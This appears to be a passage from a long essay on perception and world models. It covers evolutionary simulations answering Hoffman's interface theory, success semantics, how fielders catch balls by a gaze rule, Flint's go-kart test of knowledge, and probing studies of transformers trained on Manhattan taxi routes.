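In a heatwave the animal sweats and needs as much salt as it can get, so the four levels are now worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. If it groups the levels by amount, high sites are worth 3.5 on average and low sites 1.5, and it gets (3/4 × 3.5) + (1/4 × 1.5) = 3.0. If it groups them by payoff as before, the sites that used to be good and those that used to be bad both average 2.5, so its senses no longer help it choose and it gets 2.5.

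| | Groups by amount | Groups by payoff | Sees all four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day (1, 3, 3, 1) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Heatwave (1, 2, 3, 4) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The main reply to Hoffman is based on this reversal. An animal whose goals change needs senses that represent the facts, because it can use the same facts for each goal. Senses tuned to one goal may be useless for the next.

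The reversal alone doesn't settle the matter. If half of all days are heatwaves, both groupings average 2.5. An animal would then do better by separating the poorest sites from all the others, which would yield 2.25 on ordinary days and 2.88 in heatwaves, or 2.56 overall. That grouping happens to preserve the order of amounts, but we would need to examine more goals and more levels to see whether this is a general tendency.

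Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) investigated this by simulating evolution in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. They give the example of a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools. When choosing where to lay, it loses nothing by seeing very salty and very fresh pools as the same. But it also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water.

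In the simulations, a resource came in 11 amounts, and each animal saw every amount as either red or green. The first 1,000 animals had random colour schemes. In each of 100 rounds, an animal worked out which colour was worth more for its current task and chose a resource of that colour. Animals with higher payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their colour schemes with occasional mutations. Berke and colleagues counted a colour scheme as veridical if a single boundary separated the reds from the greens. They left out tasks in which the payoff simply rose or fell with the amount, because those tasks would trivially favour veridical schemes.

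After 1,500 generations with only one task, a veridical scheme was the most common in 8 per cent of simulations, much as Hoffman would expect. The figure was 12 per cent with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. Animals may need far fewer than 2,000 tasks to evolve veridical perception, because many of the simulated tasks were nearly the same. Berke and colleagues also ran simulations with just two tasks and varied how much their payoffs overlapped. Veridical schemes were the most common in about 10 per cent of simulations when the tasks were almost identical, 91 per cent when they overlapped by half, and all of them when they overlapped by a tenth.

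Perception that counts as "veridical" in these simulations can still be coarse. Most of the winning animals divided the 11 amounts into a group of five and a group of six, so they could tell a lot from a little but not seven units from eleven. Every animal also knew exactly what each amount was worth for its current task. The simulations therefore support the view that changing goals favour senses that preserve order, which is much less than seeing the world as it is.

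Martínez used a different model, inspired by bark beetles that choose a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. His beetle compares three trees. It perceives the strength of their smell, from 0 to 1, as one of four sensations, and it sees whether the bark is dark or light. The best strength is 0.2 for dark trees and 0.8 for light ones. A beetle with senses tuned to the payoffs of light trees gets an average payoff of 0.39, and one that tries to mark the best smells for both barks with the same sensation gets 0.44. A beetle whose sensations follow the strength of the smell gets 0.66, because it can choose the weakest smell when the bark is dark and the strongest when it is light. This beetle does best when the two best strengths are more than about 0.15 apart.

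The comparison seems to favour the third beetle, however, because it adjusts its choice to the bark, while the other two rank their sensations in the same way whatever the bark. Part of its lead therefore comes from how it uses its sensations, not from the sensations themselves. Berke and colleagues avoid this problem because all their animals adjust their choices to the task. In Martínez's model, even an animal with only one goal can need the facts. The beetle cannot learn much about a tree's value from smell or bark alone, so it does best if its nose registers the smell and it judges the value only once it has both pieces of information. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci and colleagues similarly find that partly accurate vision is the more successful kind in environments that change.

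Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* (2026), a preprint, offers a proof of what Berke and colleagues found by simulation, and it resembles a theorem about artificial agents with many goals. It assumes that an animal has the same senses for all its tasks. For any two states of the world, a and b, it defines

σ²(a, b) = the average over tasks of (payoff of a − payoff of b)²

If σ² is above zero, an animal that can't tell a from b will sometimes misjudge what they are worth. Natural selection therefore favours telling them apart, as far as the animal's number of categories allows. If ordinary days and heatwaves are equally common, σ² is (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5 for one and four units of salt, and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for two and three. An animal with three categories should merge two and three units, so that it can still tell the poorest sites from the richest. States that are worth the same for every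 task have a σ² of zero, and the animal can merge them without loss. Dalla Riva calls the result *ecological veridicality*, meaning that perception is as faithful as the animal's needs require. Hoffman's theorem is the special case with a single task.

### Replies on Hoffman's behalf

In a 2012 paper quoted by Berke and colleagues, Hoffman and Manish Singh wrote that there was "no principled reason why" serving more needs should make perception veridical, and that the question would stay open until someone developed detailed models. The models now suggest a reason, which is that each new need is likely to require distinguishing states that the earlier ones did not.

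Tuning an animal's senses to one payoff function that combines all its needs doesn't help if the animal sorts sites the same way in all conditions. *Interfacing consciousness*, a more recent statement of the theory, makes payoffs depend on the animal's condition and possible actions as well as on the world, and concludes that they will generally not share the world's structure. But an animal that sorts this way still has to choose with the same two categories on ordinary days and in heatwaves, and still loses if it can't tell one unit from four when it badly needs salt.

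Hoffman's theory would be stronger if perception itself changed with each need, so that a site with four units looked bad on an ordinary day and good in a heatwave. Berke and colleagues accept that this would rescue the theory, but they doubt that human vision works this way. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal. Some psychologists have reported that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but the effect vanished when experimenters gave participants another explanation for the backpack. Psychologists still disagree about how far goals can affect perception, so the argument from flexible goals depends on the assumption that they mostly can't. People also take up goals that none of their ancestors had, such as replacing the leg of a standing desk with a branch, and natural selection can't have produced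 a separate way of seeing for each one.

The theory still attracts popular interest. In *You're an 'avatar in a VR game,' scientist claims*, Dimitropoulos (2026) introduces it with a multiplayer racing game in virtual reality. The comparison can also count against Hoffman. The computer contains no cars, but nobody could race if the screen didn't show correctly which car was in front. An interface can hide what things are made of and still show their order correctly, so it can be veridical in the sense these models use.

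The philosopher Jonathan Cohen raised a more basic objection on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019). He says that in the simulations, a strategy that represents payoffs accurately beats one that represents resources accurately, and that this doesn't show that natural selection favours false perception. Hoffman replied, in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), that perceptions are just good enough to beat the competition and represent neither payoffs nor the world accurately. That may be so in nature, but in the salt example the payoff grouping shows exactly what each site is worth on an ordinary day. A site's worth to an animal is also a fact, though it depends on the animal as well as the site, and the animal's senses represent it accurately.

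Hoffman's theory also threatens the evidence for it, since biologists learned about evolution by using their eyes. *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, a reply from Hoffman's side on the Psychonomic Society's website, answers a critic named Hummel, who worried that if the theory is true then nobody can know it. The reply says that no scientific theory can be proved true, and that Hoffman's makes testable predictions. But the worry wasn't about proof. Unlike most theories, Hoffman's implies that the people who test it are seeing icons.

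### Truth as what makes actions succeed

Cohen's objection raises the question of what an animal's sensations represent. If two and three units of salt look the same to an animal, its sensation might mean "a moderate amount of salt" or just "a good site". One approach to such questions, *success semantics*, is to work out what would make the animal's actions succeed.

The idea comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's *Facts and Propositions* (1927). Ramsey imagines a chicken that won't eat a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with it. He suggests that we can say the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it behaves this way. Avoiding them is useful exactly when they are poisonous, so the chicken's belief is that they are poisonous, and it is true if they are. Ramsey thus explains accuracy in terms of appropriateness.

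But it is equally true that avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are bad for chickens, and the chicken may believe only that. Martínez describes the same difficulty with frogs that snap at flies. The scientists who studied the frogs' vision described it as detecting bugs within reach, whereas on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory it detects frog food.

J. T. Whyte's *Success Semantics* (1990) deals with this by considering more than one desire. He proposes that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy any desire behind them. Suppose a woman believes that it is raining. If she wants to stay dry, she takes an umbrella. If she wants her garden watered, she leaves the hose in the shed, and if she wants the park to herself, she goes for a walk. Hail would make the umbrella useful, and a football final might empty the park, but rain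 would make all three actions succeed.

The same reasoning applies to the animal that groups salt by amount. In a heatwave it goes to high sites, and if it ever needed to avoid salt it would go to low ones. Both choices succeed because high sites have three or four units of salt, so its sensation represents that amount. If an animal has only ever had one need, its successes give no reason to interpret its sensation as "a moderate amount" rather than "a good site". Changing goals therefore create selection pressure for senses that represent the facts. They also give an observer a reason to say that the senses represent those facts and not just payoffs.

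People with true beliefs often fail, which seems to count against Whyte. The traveller may be right that her train leaves from platform 4 and still miss it because the lift gets stuck. Whyte can reply that she also falsely assumed nothing would stop her from getting there. A true belief then guarantees success only if all the other beliefs behind the action are true too. This saves the proposal, but nobody can then work out what one belief is about without working out many others. It also credits the traveller with a belief about lifts, which she may never have thought about.

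People also succeed with false beliefs, as the traveller did when her fast watch made her hurry. But her success depended on what she wanted. If she had wanted to phone a friend at exactly a quarter past nine, the same belief would have made her call too early. Because Whyte requires a true belief to lead to success whatever the person wants, he can say that hers was false even though it got her onto the train.

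Whyte also relies on desires being satisfied, so he needs to say what a desire is for without assuming what beliefs and desires are about. He later suggested looking at what normally rewards the agent and makes the desire go away. This works quite well for thirst, but less well for someone who wants her grandchildren to be happy after her death, since nothing that happens then can reward her.

An observer who wants to know what the salt-seeking animals perceive has to see them in more than one condition. On an ordinary day, the animal that groups by amount chooses at random and seems unable to perceive salt, though its senses carry as much information as those of its more successful rival. In a heatwave, it picks the saltier kind of site while the rival chooses at random. An animal that did well in both conditions might perceive the amount of salt, or it might have evolved a separate set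 of sensations tuned to payoff in each condition. The observer could distinguish these possibilities by rewarding the animal for something neither it nor its ancestors had ever had a reason to seek, such as sites with exactly four units of salt.

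## Catching a ball and driving a course without predicting

The animals in the salt example have to sense something about a site before they can choose it, but a fielder in cricket or baseball can run to where a ball will come down without working out where that is. He watches the ball and adjusts his speed so that his gaze rises in a particular way, which brings him to the right spot. To a spectator, he appears to have predicted where the ball will land.

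### The gaze rule

Suppose a ball starts at the height of the fielder's eyes, comes back down to that height T seconds later, and meets no air resistance. Its height above eye level after t seconds is

y = (g/2) × t × (T − t)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The ball's horizontal speed v stays the same, so it still has v × (T − t) metres to cover before it reaches the landing point. If the fielder is standing at that point and looks up at the ball at an angle α, the tangent of α is the height divided by the horizontal distance:

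tan α = (g/2) t (T − t) / [v (T − t)] = g t / (2v)

The two factors of (T − t) cancel, so the tangent rises at the constant rate g / (2v), however long the flight lasts. If v is 15 metres per second, the rate is 9.8/30, or about 0.33 per second. The angle keeps rising even while the ball is falling, but more and more slowly. In a flight of three seconds, it rises by 18 degrees in the first second, 15 in the second and 11 in the third.

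The table gives the tangent for three fielders who stand still and watch this ball, which lands 45 metres from where it started.

| Time | 5 m too far back | At the landing point | 5 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 2 seconds | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 2.5 seconds | 0.49 | 0.82 | 2.45 |

If a fielder is too far back, the tangent rises more and more slowly, then drops to zero as the ball falls in front of him. If he is too far forward, it rises faster and faster as the ball passes over his head. So he can tell which way to run by whether the tangent's rise is slowing down or speeding up.

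Once he is running, the fielder can adjust his speed to keep the tangent rising at a constant rate, without knowing g or v. His horizontal distance from the ball is y / tan α. When the ball comes down to eye level, y is zero and tan α is still positive, so the distance is zero and he can catch the ball. If the fielder who is five metres too far back waits half a second, the tangent is then rising at 0.28 per second. To hold it at that rate, he speeds up over the next second or so, then runs forward at a little over two metres per second and meets the ball at the 45-metre mark.

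The physics of this goes back to a 1968 article by Chapman, who assumed that the fielder runs at a constant speed and the ball flies in a perfect parabola. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, point out that a fielder could only choose that speed in advance if he already knew where and when the ball would land. They add that he doesn't need to, because any constant rate for the tangent will bring him to the ball if he can run fast enough to maintain it, though his speed will usually vary on the way. The argument about y and tan α also doesn't assume a parabola, which matters because air resistance can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 per cent.

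### How fielders run

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, including a professional footballer and a man who had played professional-level cricket. A bowling machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls at each catcher, varying the speed unpredictably so that they landed up to ten metres in front of or behind him. From the film and the flight of the ball, McLeod and Dienes calculated how each fielder's gaze angle had changed. In 39 of a random sample of 42 successful catches, they found no reliable departure from a constant rate. One fielder set off too slowly for a ball that was going over his head. The tangent of his gaze angle kept accelerating, and he kept speeding up until the ball passed just out of his reach.

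The fielders were still moving when they caught the ball, unless it fell within a metre or two of them. In a second experiment, the machine fired the ball at a steeper angle, so that it landed in much the same place but took about four seconds instead of three. The fielder ran more slowly and again arrived with the ball. McLeod and Dienes argue that arriving only as the ball does would be a pointless risk for someone who knew where he was going. They also note that in 74 per cent of catches the fielder had set off in the right direction within 0.84 seconds, when balls that will land ten metres apart have hardly begun to separate. That may be enough time to see which way to run, but probably not how far.

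McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2001), in *Toward a Unified Fielder Theory*, conclude that the fielder's strategy gets him to the right place without giving him knowledge of where it is. They add that they did not test directly whether fielders know where the ball will land, so a fielder might have this knowledge and not use it. They also concede that many different paths would keep the gaze rising in the right way, and that nobody yet knew why people choose the one they do.

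If McLeod and Dienes are right, the fielder is a clear case of competent goal-pursuit. His final position tracks the landing point very closely. If the ball had carried three metres further, he would have finished three metres further back. But halfway through a run, nothing in him represents the landing point. He responds instead to whether the rise of his gaze is speeding up or slowing down.

### What catchers say about their gaze

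He may also be wrong about that fact if asked. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, first asked 18 people who thought themselves better than average at ball games how they decide whether to run forwards or backwards. Only one, a physics graduate student trying to work out the answer from first principles, mentioned the angle of his gaze, and his account of how people use it was wrong. Some of the others put it down to experience. The rest said they watched for the top of the ball's flight, and ran forward if it was nearer to the thrower than to them. This can't be how they do it, because fielders set off before the ball reaches the top, and someone facing the ball can't see when it gets there because his gaze keeps rising.

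In the second experiment, 24 students heard an explanation of gaze angle and then described how theirs would change if they stood still while someone threw them a ball from eight metres away. The imagined throws ranged from one that fell short to one that flew overhead. Three judges scored the descriptions. The average score was 98 per cent for one kind of throw, but only 28 per cent for a ball caught in front of the eyes, which is the case that catching depends on. A third of the students said their gaze would rise and then fall symmetrically. The students were about as confident of their answers for this throw as for the others, and the good players did no better than people who never played.

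The third experiment made the question as easy as possible. Nine students caught balls while attending to their gaze, and after each throw they chose from seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. Reed and colleagues then examined film of the catch each student had made closest to eye level. In all nine catches, the gaze rose throughout, at a decreasing rate. One student chose that description, six said their gaze had risen and then stayed level, and two said it had dropped sharply at the last moment.

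Six of these nine answers were nearly right, since a rise that is slowing down is easy to mistake for one that has stopped. Reed and colleagues reply that people in earlier work had controlled the rise at angles above 50 degrees, steeper than any in this experiment, so they must be able to detect it. But that shows only that people can use the rise when they run, which isn't in dispute, and not that they can notice it well enough to describe it. The confident mistakes in the second experiment seem to be better evidence, even though those students were only imagining the ball.

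Catchers' answers are false, like the householder's "no" to the murderer, but catchers aren't hiding anything, so paying them to tell the truth would make no difference. They seem to reason that the ball comes down and their eyes follow it, so their gaze must come down too. Reed and colleagues think this may be why people can't consciously control this part of the skill. Anyone who ran so that his gaze rose and then fell would miss the ball, so catchers are better off if their theory can't interfere with their running.

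They describe what guides the running as unconscious knowledge. They think the rule is built into the strengths of connections between nerve cells, rather than held in the catcher's head as an unspoken sentence about gaze angles. They cite a simulated network by McLeod and Maass that took the changing gaze angle as input and produced an acceleration forwards or backwards. After about 50 generations of selection for getting close to the ball, the network ran, as people do, so that its gaze rose at a decreasing rate.

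Hetherington considers the running an intelligent action but not a knowing one, because the fielder isn't trying to convey a truth. Reed and colleagues see no reason to reserve the word "knowledge" for what people can put into concepts. Either way, the fielder has a skill and a false belief about how it works, and an observer who relied on interviews would badly underestimate that skill.

### A catcher that predicts

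McLeod and Dienes took the fielder's late arrival as a sign that he doesn't know where the ball will land. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, give a reason to doubt this. They simulated a catcher that predicts using an internal model of how balls fly and how its own body moves, so it has a world model in the sense used here. At each step it estimates where the ball is and how uncertain that estimate is, plans the rest of its run, carries out the first part of the plan, and then looks again and makes a new one. The best plan is the one with the lowest total penalty for finishing away from the ball, being uncertain and using energy.

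Belousov and colleagues based the catcher's sprinting on Usain Bolt's and gave it some human limitations. It saw a ball less clearly at the edge of its vision and ran more slowly backwards than forwards. They then tested it on a catch from an earlier experiment with people, in which the ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and the catcher started about six metres from where the ball would land. The simulated catcher watched the ball and ran in a curve, as people had. The tangent of its gaze angle rose at a nearly constant rate, although nobody had programmed it to follow the gaze rule.

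So a catcher that predicts and one that only follows the rule can make the same run, which weakens the argument from late arrival. A catcher may have a good idea of where a high ball will come down and still run slowly, either to save energy or to keep watching the ball because it is unsure of its prediction.

The two catchers differ when the ball goes too far over their heads to reach by running backwards. The simulated catcher then turned its back on the ball, sprinted, and turned round again when it was close enough. The gaze rule no longer described its run. A fielder with only the gaze rule couldn't make this catch, because he has nothing to guide him when he isn't looking at the ball. Belousov and colleagues quote the physicist Peter Brancazio, who wrote that the best outfielders can do this and then wait for the ball to arrive. If he is right, some fielders can predict where a ball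 will land when they have to.

Belousov and colleagues also varied how predictable the ball was and how quickly the catcher reacted. When the ball was predictable and the catcher's reactions were slow, the catcher relied on its prediction and ran. When the ball was unpredictable, the catcher kept turning round to look. Slow reactions and an unpredictable ball together made it miss. Belousov and colleagues suggest that a baseball outfielder, who has about three seconds and reacts in about a fifth of a second, has time to keep watching. Baseball's catcher, behind the batter, has so little time that he may have to rely on prediction.

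They present their model as a unifying explanation of how people catch. But the model shows only that someone who predicted and planned this way would run as people do, and someone following McLeod and Dienes's gaze rule would run the same way. An observer can't tell which method a fielder is using by filming more ordinary catches. He could learn more if the floodlights failed halfway through the ball's flight. A fielder following the gaze rule would then have nothing to adjust his speed to, while one who had predicted the landing point could keep running towards it.

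### Flint's go-karts

Engineers have used the fielder's method too. *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (2020) describes a simulated robot, inspired by this method, that moves along a line to meet a ball it sees through a camera. An observer might want to find out what such a machine knows without relying on its own reports. Alex Flint, an independent researcher, tried to define knowledge in a way that would allow this, in a series of online posts about what it means physically for knowledge to build up inside a system.

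Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, considers a definition closer to appropriateness, in which knowledge is whatever brings about effective, goal-directed action. He had already rejected mutual information as a definition because it doesn't distinguish raw recordings from a useful model built from them. The action-based definition is hard to turn into something an observer could measure.

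Flint's first example is a computer that scans the sky for a satellite. It has only enough power to send one message, so it has to be sure of the satellite's position before it transmits. At first, it has about the same chance of success wherever the satellite is. As it picks up signals, it settles on one position, and just before it transmits, it will do very well if the satellite is there and badly if the satellite is anywhere else. Flint finds this surprising because people usually think knowledge makes an agent more flexible, and here it makes the agent depend more on the world being a certain way. He says the same of someone from a community without technology who learns to use a search engine. She manages far better than before, but would manage worse in a world where search engines gave false answers.

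Flint uses this dependence to measure knowledge, and explains how with three go-karts. The first has a camera, works out the shape of each turn as it approaches, and plans its steering. The second gets round the course by driving straight until it bumps into a wall, correcting its direction a little and carrying on. The third drives exactly like the second, but it also has various sensors and saves everything they detect on a hard drive, without ever using the data.

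The test, which Flint describes as kidnapping the agent, goes like this:

1. Let the kart drive until it is entering a right-hand turn.
2. Freeze the world and replace the turn with a left-hand one.
3. Let the kart go on, and measure how well it takes the left-hand turn.
4. Measure how well the same kart takes the same left-hand turn when it has been approaching it all along.
5. Repeat this with many similar courses. The further the kart's performance in step 3 falls short of its performance in step 4, on the whole, the more it had learned about the course it was on.

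Suppose the kart with the camera normally takes the left-hand turn in four seconds, but needs seven after the switch because it has begun to steer right, a shortfall of three seconds. The kart that bumps along the walls takes nine seconds in either case, so it has no shortfall. It is still the slower kart, and Flint says he isn't crediting it with any advantage. The third kart has more information about the course on its hard drive than the first has in its model, but it also takes nine seconds either way. Flint counts this as a success for the test, since his earlier definitions had wrongly put the third kart ahead of the first.

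### What the test detects

The test checks for information that an agent is using and doesn't require questioning the agent. It also distinguishes knowledge from a fixed habit. A kart that treated every turn as a right-hand one would do badly on left-hand turns, but being moved to them would not make it do any worse, so it would have no shortfall.

This test can give a false sign of knowledge, though. Suppose that while a fielder is running back for a long ball, someone replaces it in mid-air with one that will fall short. A fielder who had turned his back to sprint to the first landing point would have no chance of catching it. A fielder who was only following the gaze rule never knew where either ball would land, but he would also do worse than if he had faced the second ball from the start, because he has run several metres the wrong way. To measure only what the fielder had learned, the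 observer would have to give him the position and speed he would have had if he had faced the second ball from the start, while leaving his mind as it was, which is possible in a simulation but hardly on a cricket field.

The kart with the camera has a milder form of the same problem, since its commitment to the right-hand turn comes partly from its wheels and momentum. Wear could also mislead the observer. If hours of right-hand turns had bent a kart's steering to the right, the kart would take a left-hand turn worse than if it had spent those hours on a left-handed course, but few people would call the bent steering knowledge of the course's direction.

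The test also misses any knowledge that is equally useful on both courses. The first kart may have learned how well its tyres grip, but this helps it just as much when the turn goes left. The observer would discover this knowledge only by moving the kart to an icy course. As with Millar's roses, he has to decide which alternatives matter before he can get a result.

He also can't easily compare two karts. Flint says the test would work even on a kart built for courses that change shape, as long as the kart took time to build up its model. But a kart that learned a new turn in a tenth of a second would have a much smaller shortfall than one that took three seconds, even if both had known the first turn equally well.

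### The chart that sank

Flint gives up the definition because of a different case. A ship sails along a coast, and the people aboard draw an accurate chart of it. The ship sinks before anyone uses or shares the chart. No action ever depended on it, so by the test there was no knowledge. Yet a visitor aboard would have seen an accurate chart taking shape, and Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that this was knowledge just because nobody used it later. He concludes that a definition ought to include knowledge that is never used, or else come with an explanation of why it can't.

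Several readers replied that whether the ship has knowledge depends on who could have used the chart. Charlie Steiner wrote that people think of the ship as having knowledge because they expect charts to be legible to someone. An observer could try to identify legible things from the positions of their atoms, but Steiner thinks this would give strange results in unusual cases unless the observer also described the surroundings from something like Dennett's intentional stance and asked who might read the chart.

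Another comment on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* accuses Flint of using two senses of "containing knowledge". In one sense, an object contains knowledge whether or not anybody can get at it, while in the other it matters how easily a particular agent can extract it. The sunken chart contains knowledge only in the first sense. If it counts, so should the hard drive on the third kart, since someone could retrieve that too and find accurate records. The commenter allows for a difference of degree, because a sailor can steer by a chart almost at once, whereas a driver would need a lot of computation to get the shape of the track from raw sensor data.

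A further comment is an attempt to include the user in the definition. Knowledge of a coast is building up in a parchment chart, for a particular helmsman, to the extent that he can fit his steering to the coast by looking at the chart instead of the coast. For him to be using this knowledge means that he would steer differently if someone altered the chart, and that without it he would reach his destination in fewer of the situations he might face. It also means that seeing the coast would help him little while he has the chart, but a great deal if he didn't have it. On this definition, 10,000 hours of film shot from ships also contain knowledge of the coast, but less of it, because he can't steer by the film until he has worked through it.

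The account covers a helmsman who uses the chart, but it doesn't yet explain what it means to say that a helmsman *could* use it. The commenter suggests that he could if some small change, such as bringing the chart aboard, would lead him to use it. But a helmsman on the other side of the world may have no wish to visit the coast on the chart. He would start using it only if his aims changed, and that isn't a small change.

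The commenter johnswentworth treats a lack of information as a constraint on choice, which may help here. He imagines that an agent chooses an action for every way the world could be. A medieval smith might like to work two kinds of iron differently, but if he can't tell them apart he has to treat them the same. A piece of paper whose marks depend on the kind of iron removes the constraint, provided he can act on the marks. So one could measure the chart by the choices it opened up for the crew, even if they died before they could make them.

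This would also explain why Flint's intuitions about the ship and the third kart differ. The ship had people aboard who could read the chart, and they would have steered by it if they had decided to sail home along the same coast. If someone had then switched the coast for another, as in Flint's test, they would have run onto rocks that a crew without a chart might have avoided by going slowly and measuring the depth. The test can therefore detect the chart if the observer gives the crew a reason to use it before the ship sinks. The crew had the knowledge all along, just as Hetherington says people keep abilities they are not exercising. The third kart has no program that can read its hard drive, so giving it a different task would change nothing. A ship that drew its chart automatically with nobody aboard would have been much more like the kart.

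One drawback of this answer is that it mentions users and aims, while Flint wanted a definition at the level of physics. It also leaves him with a practical problem, which comes up in the comments when someone asks how to find out what a robot vacuum cleaner believes if its owner doesn't trust its answers. Suppose the vacuum cleaner had built a detailed model of the people in the house but had so far cleaned the floor without using it. Moving it to another house would show only what it had learned about floors. Its owner could try to find a task for which it would use the model, but he would have to guess what the model was about. He could instead open the vacuum cleaner and look for the model directly, but he would also find every recording it had ever made and would have to work out which of them it could use.

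## Good directions from an incoherent street map

The owner of the robot vacuum cleaner could test it in new conditions or open it up. Researchers have done both with neural networks that give taxi directions in Manhattan, and the two methods at first seemed to lead to opposite conclusions.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained several *transformers*, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, on routes through a street map with 4,580 intersections. The routes were based on records of real taxi rides. Each one listed the origin, the destination and then a series of compass directions, such as "north, north-east, east". The transformers learned only to predict the next item in such lists. They never saw a map, and intersections appeared only as labels.

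The *shortest-route model* was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, the *traffic model* on 31 million routes that allowed for delays, and the *random-walk model* on 91 million routes in which the taxi wanders before it stops.

Vafa and colleagues then gave the models pairs of origins and destinations that had not appeared together in training. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the models' routes followed real streets all the way to the destination. The shortest-route model found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time, so a passenger would have had good reason to think it knew Manhattan.

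### Forcing a detour

At each step of a route, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's direction with another legal one, chosen at random, and the model had to continue from the taxi's new position. They made sure the taxi could still reach its destination. The table gives the percentage of valid routes.

| Chance of a detour at each step | Shortest-route model | Random-walk model |
|---|---|---|
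| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

A 1 per cent chance of a detour at each step lowered the shortest-route model's score by 30 points. Its training routes have about 38 directions on average, and over 38 steps the chance of at least one detour is 1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 32 per cent. So a single unexpected turn was apparently enough to make it fail on almost any route. Like the neighbour who could get home only on a dry day, the model failed when conditions changed, but it hadn't simply memorised its routes, since it could find routes between new pairs of places.

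The random-walk model handles detours much better, probably because its training routes were full of pointless turns. But it also fails when detours are frequent enough. When the researchers forced a detour at three steps in four, always in the legal direction the model had rated least likely, only 51 per cent of its routes were valid. The method resembles Flint's go-kart test, except that it changes only the taxi's position, not the course.

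### Same place, same continuations

A model might fail after a detour because it plans badly, not because it has the streets wrong. Vafa and colleagues therefore also tested whether a model's directions were consistent with a single map. Suppose a town has eight intersections in two rows, and two-way streets join each one to its neighbours:

| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | F | G | H |

A taxi can get from A to F by going east and then south, or south and then east. Both routes end at the same intersection, so the same moves are possible after either one. If a model accepts "east, east" after one route but rejects it after the other, it has treated one intersection as two. Vafa and colleagues call this a failure of *compression*.

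A taxi starting at A reaches B by going east once and C by going east twice. It can go east, west or south from either B or C, so the next direction alone can't show whether a model distinguishes the two intersections. But the taxi can go east twice from B and only once from C. A model that accepts "east, east" at both has treated them as the same intersection, which is a failure of *distinction*.

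A common check had been whether a model's next move was legal, and all three taxi models passed it almost 100 per cent of the time. Vafa and colleagues show that a program can do this well without any information about the board. In a version of Connect-4 with columns 1,000 discs high, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

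The shortest-route model scored 10 per cent on compression, the traffic model 5 per cent and the random-walk model 50 per cent. The random-walk model also identified nearly all the continuations that distinguish one place from another, while the shortest-route model identified 20 per cent.

The compression test is severe, though. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the model failed if any of them contained a direction to which it assigned a probability below 1 per cent after the other route. If each continuation had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of containing such a direction, the model would fail the test half the time. So a score of 50 per cent doesn't mean that the random-walk model went wrong on half its journeys.

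Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's directions implied. They collected routes between 6,400 random pairs of places and used real streets wherever these fitted, adding a false street only when a route made no sense without one. Even so, the random-walk model's map has streets labelled "north-west" that run east, and streets that would have to pass above others. Occasional errors don't seem to explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map.

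### Opening the random-walk model

Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map inside the random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the network's internal activity over many moments when the taxi was there, then subtracted the overall average to get a pattern characteristic of that place. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could use these patterns to recognise the place from the network's activity at least nine times in ten on new rides.

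The model might not have used these patterns, just as the go-kart never used the data on its hard drive. To find out, Beckmann and colleagues put the taxi one move from its destination, removed the pattern for its real position, and added the pattern for another intersection from which the last move was in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model gave the direction that would have been right from the false position. It never gave that direction without the edit, and gave it in only 8 per cent of trials when they used patterns for random intersections.

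The network also represents the streets. Beckmann and colleagues activated the pattern for one intersection and fed in a legal move. For 77 per cent of the streets they tested, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most. This is good evidence of a world model, though evidently an imperfect one, because the network is predicting where a move will take the taxi.

The map is absurd mainly because the network packs more than 4,500 of these patterns into a small part of its internal space, where they overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become the strongest, and the model may give a direction that is legal only there. The signal is especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such moments make up 0.1 per cent of the model's normal rides but 5.4 per cent of rides between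 random pairs of places, which Vafa and colleagues had used to draw their map. The random-walk model has a map but sometimes misidentifies the taxi's position on it.

The compression test seems to have detected the same problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. In every pair, the network's activity matched the right intersection after both routes, including in the 94 pairs where the model failed the test. The model made its mistakes later, during the long continuations.

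This defence of the model is only partly successful. Beckmann and colleagues tried strengthening the pattern for the taxi's true position after every move. On rides with frequent forced detours, the success rate rose from 63 to 72 per cent and the compression score from 52 to 69. If the model's only problem were losing track of the taxi's position, one would expect a bigger improvement, unless the correction was too crude.

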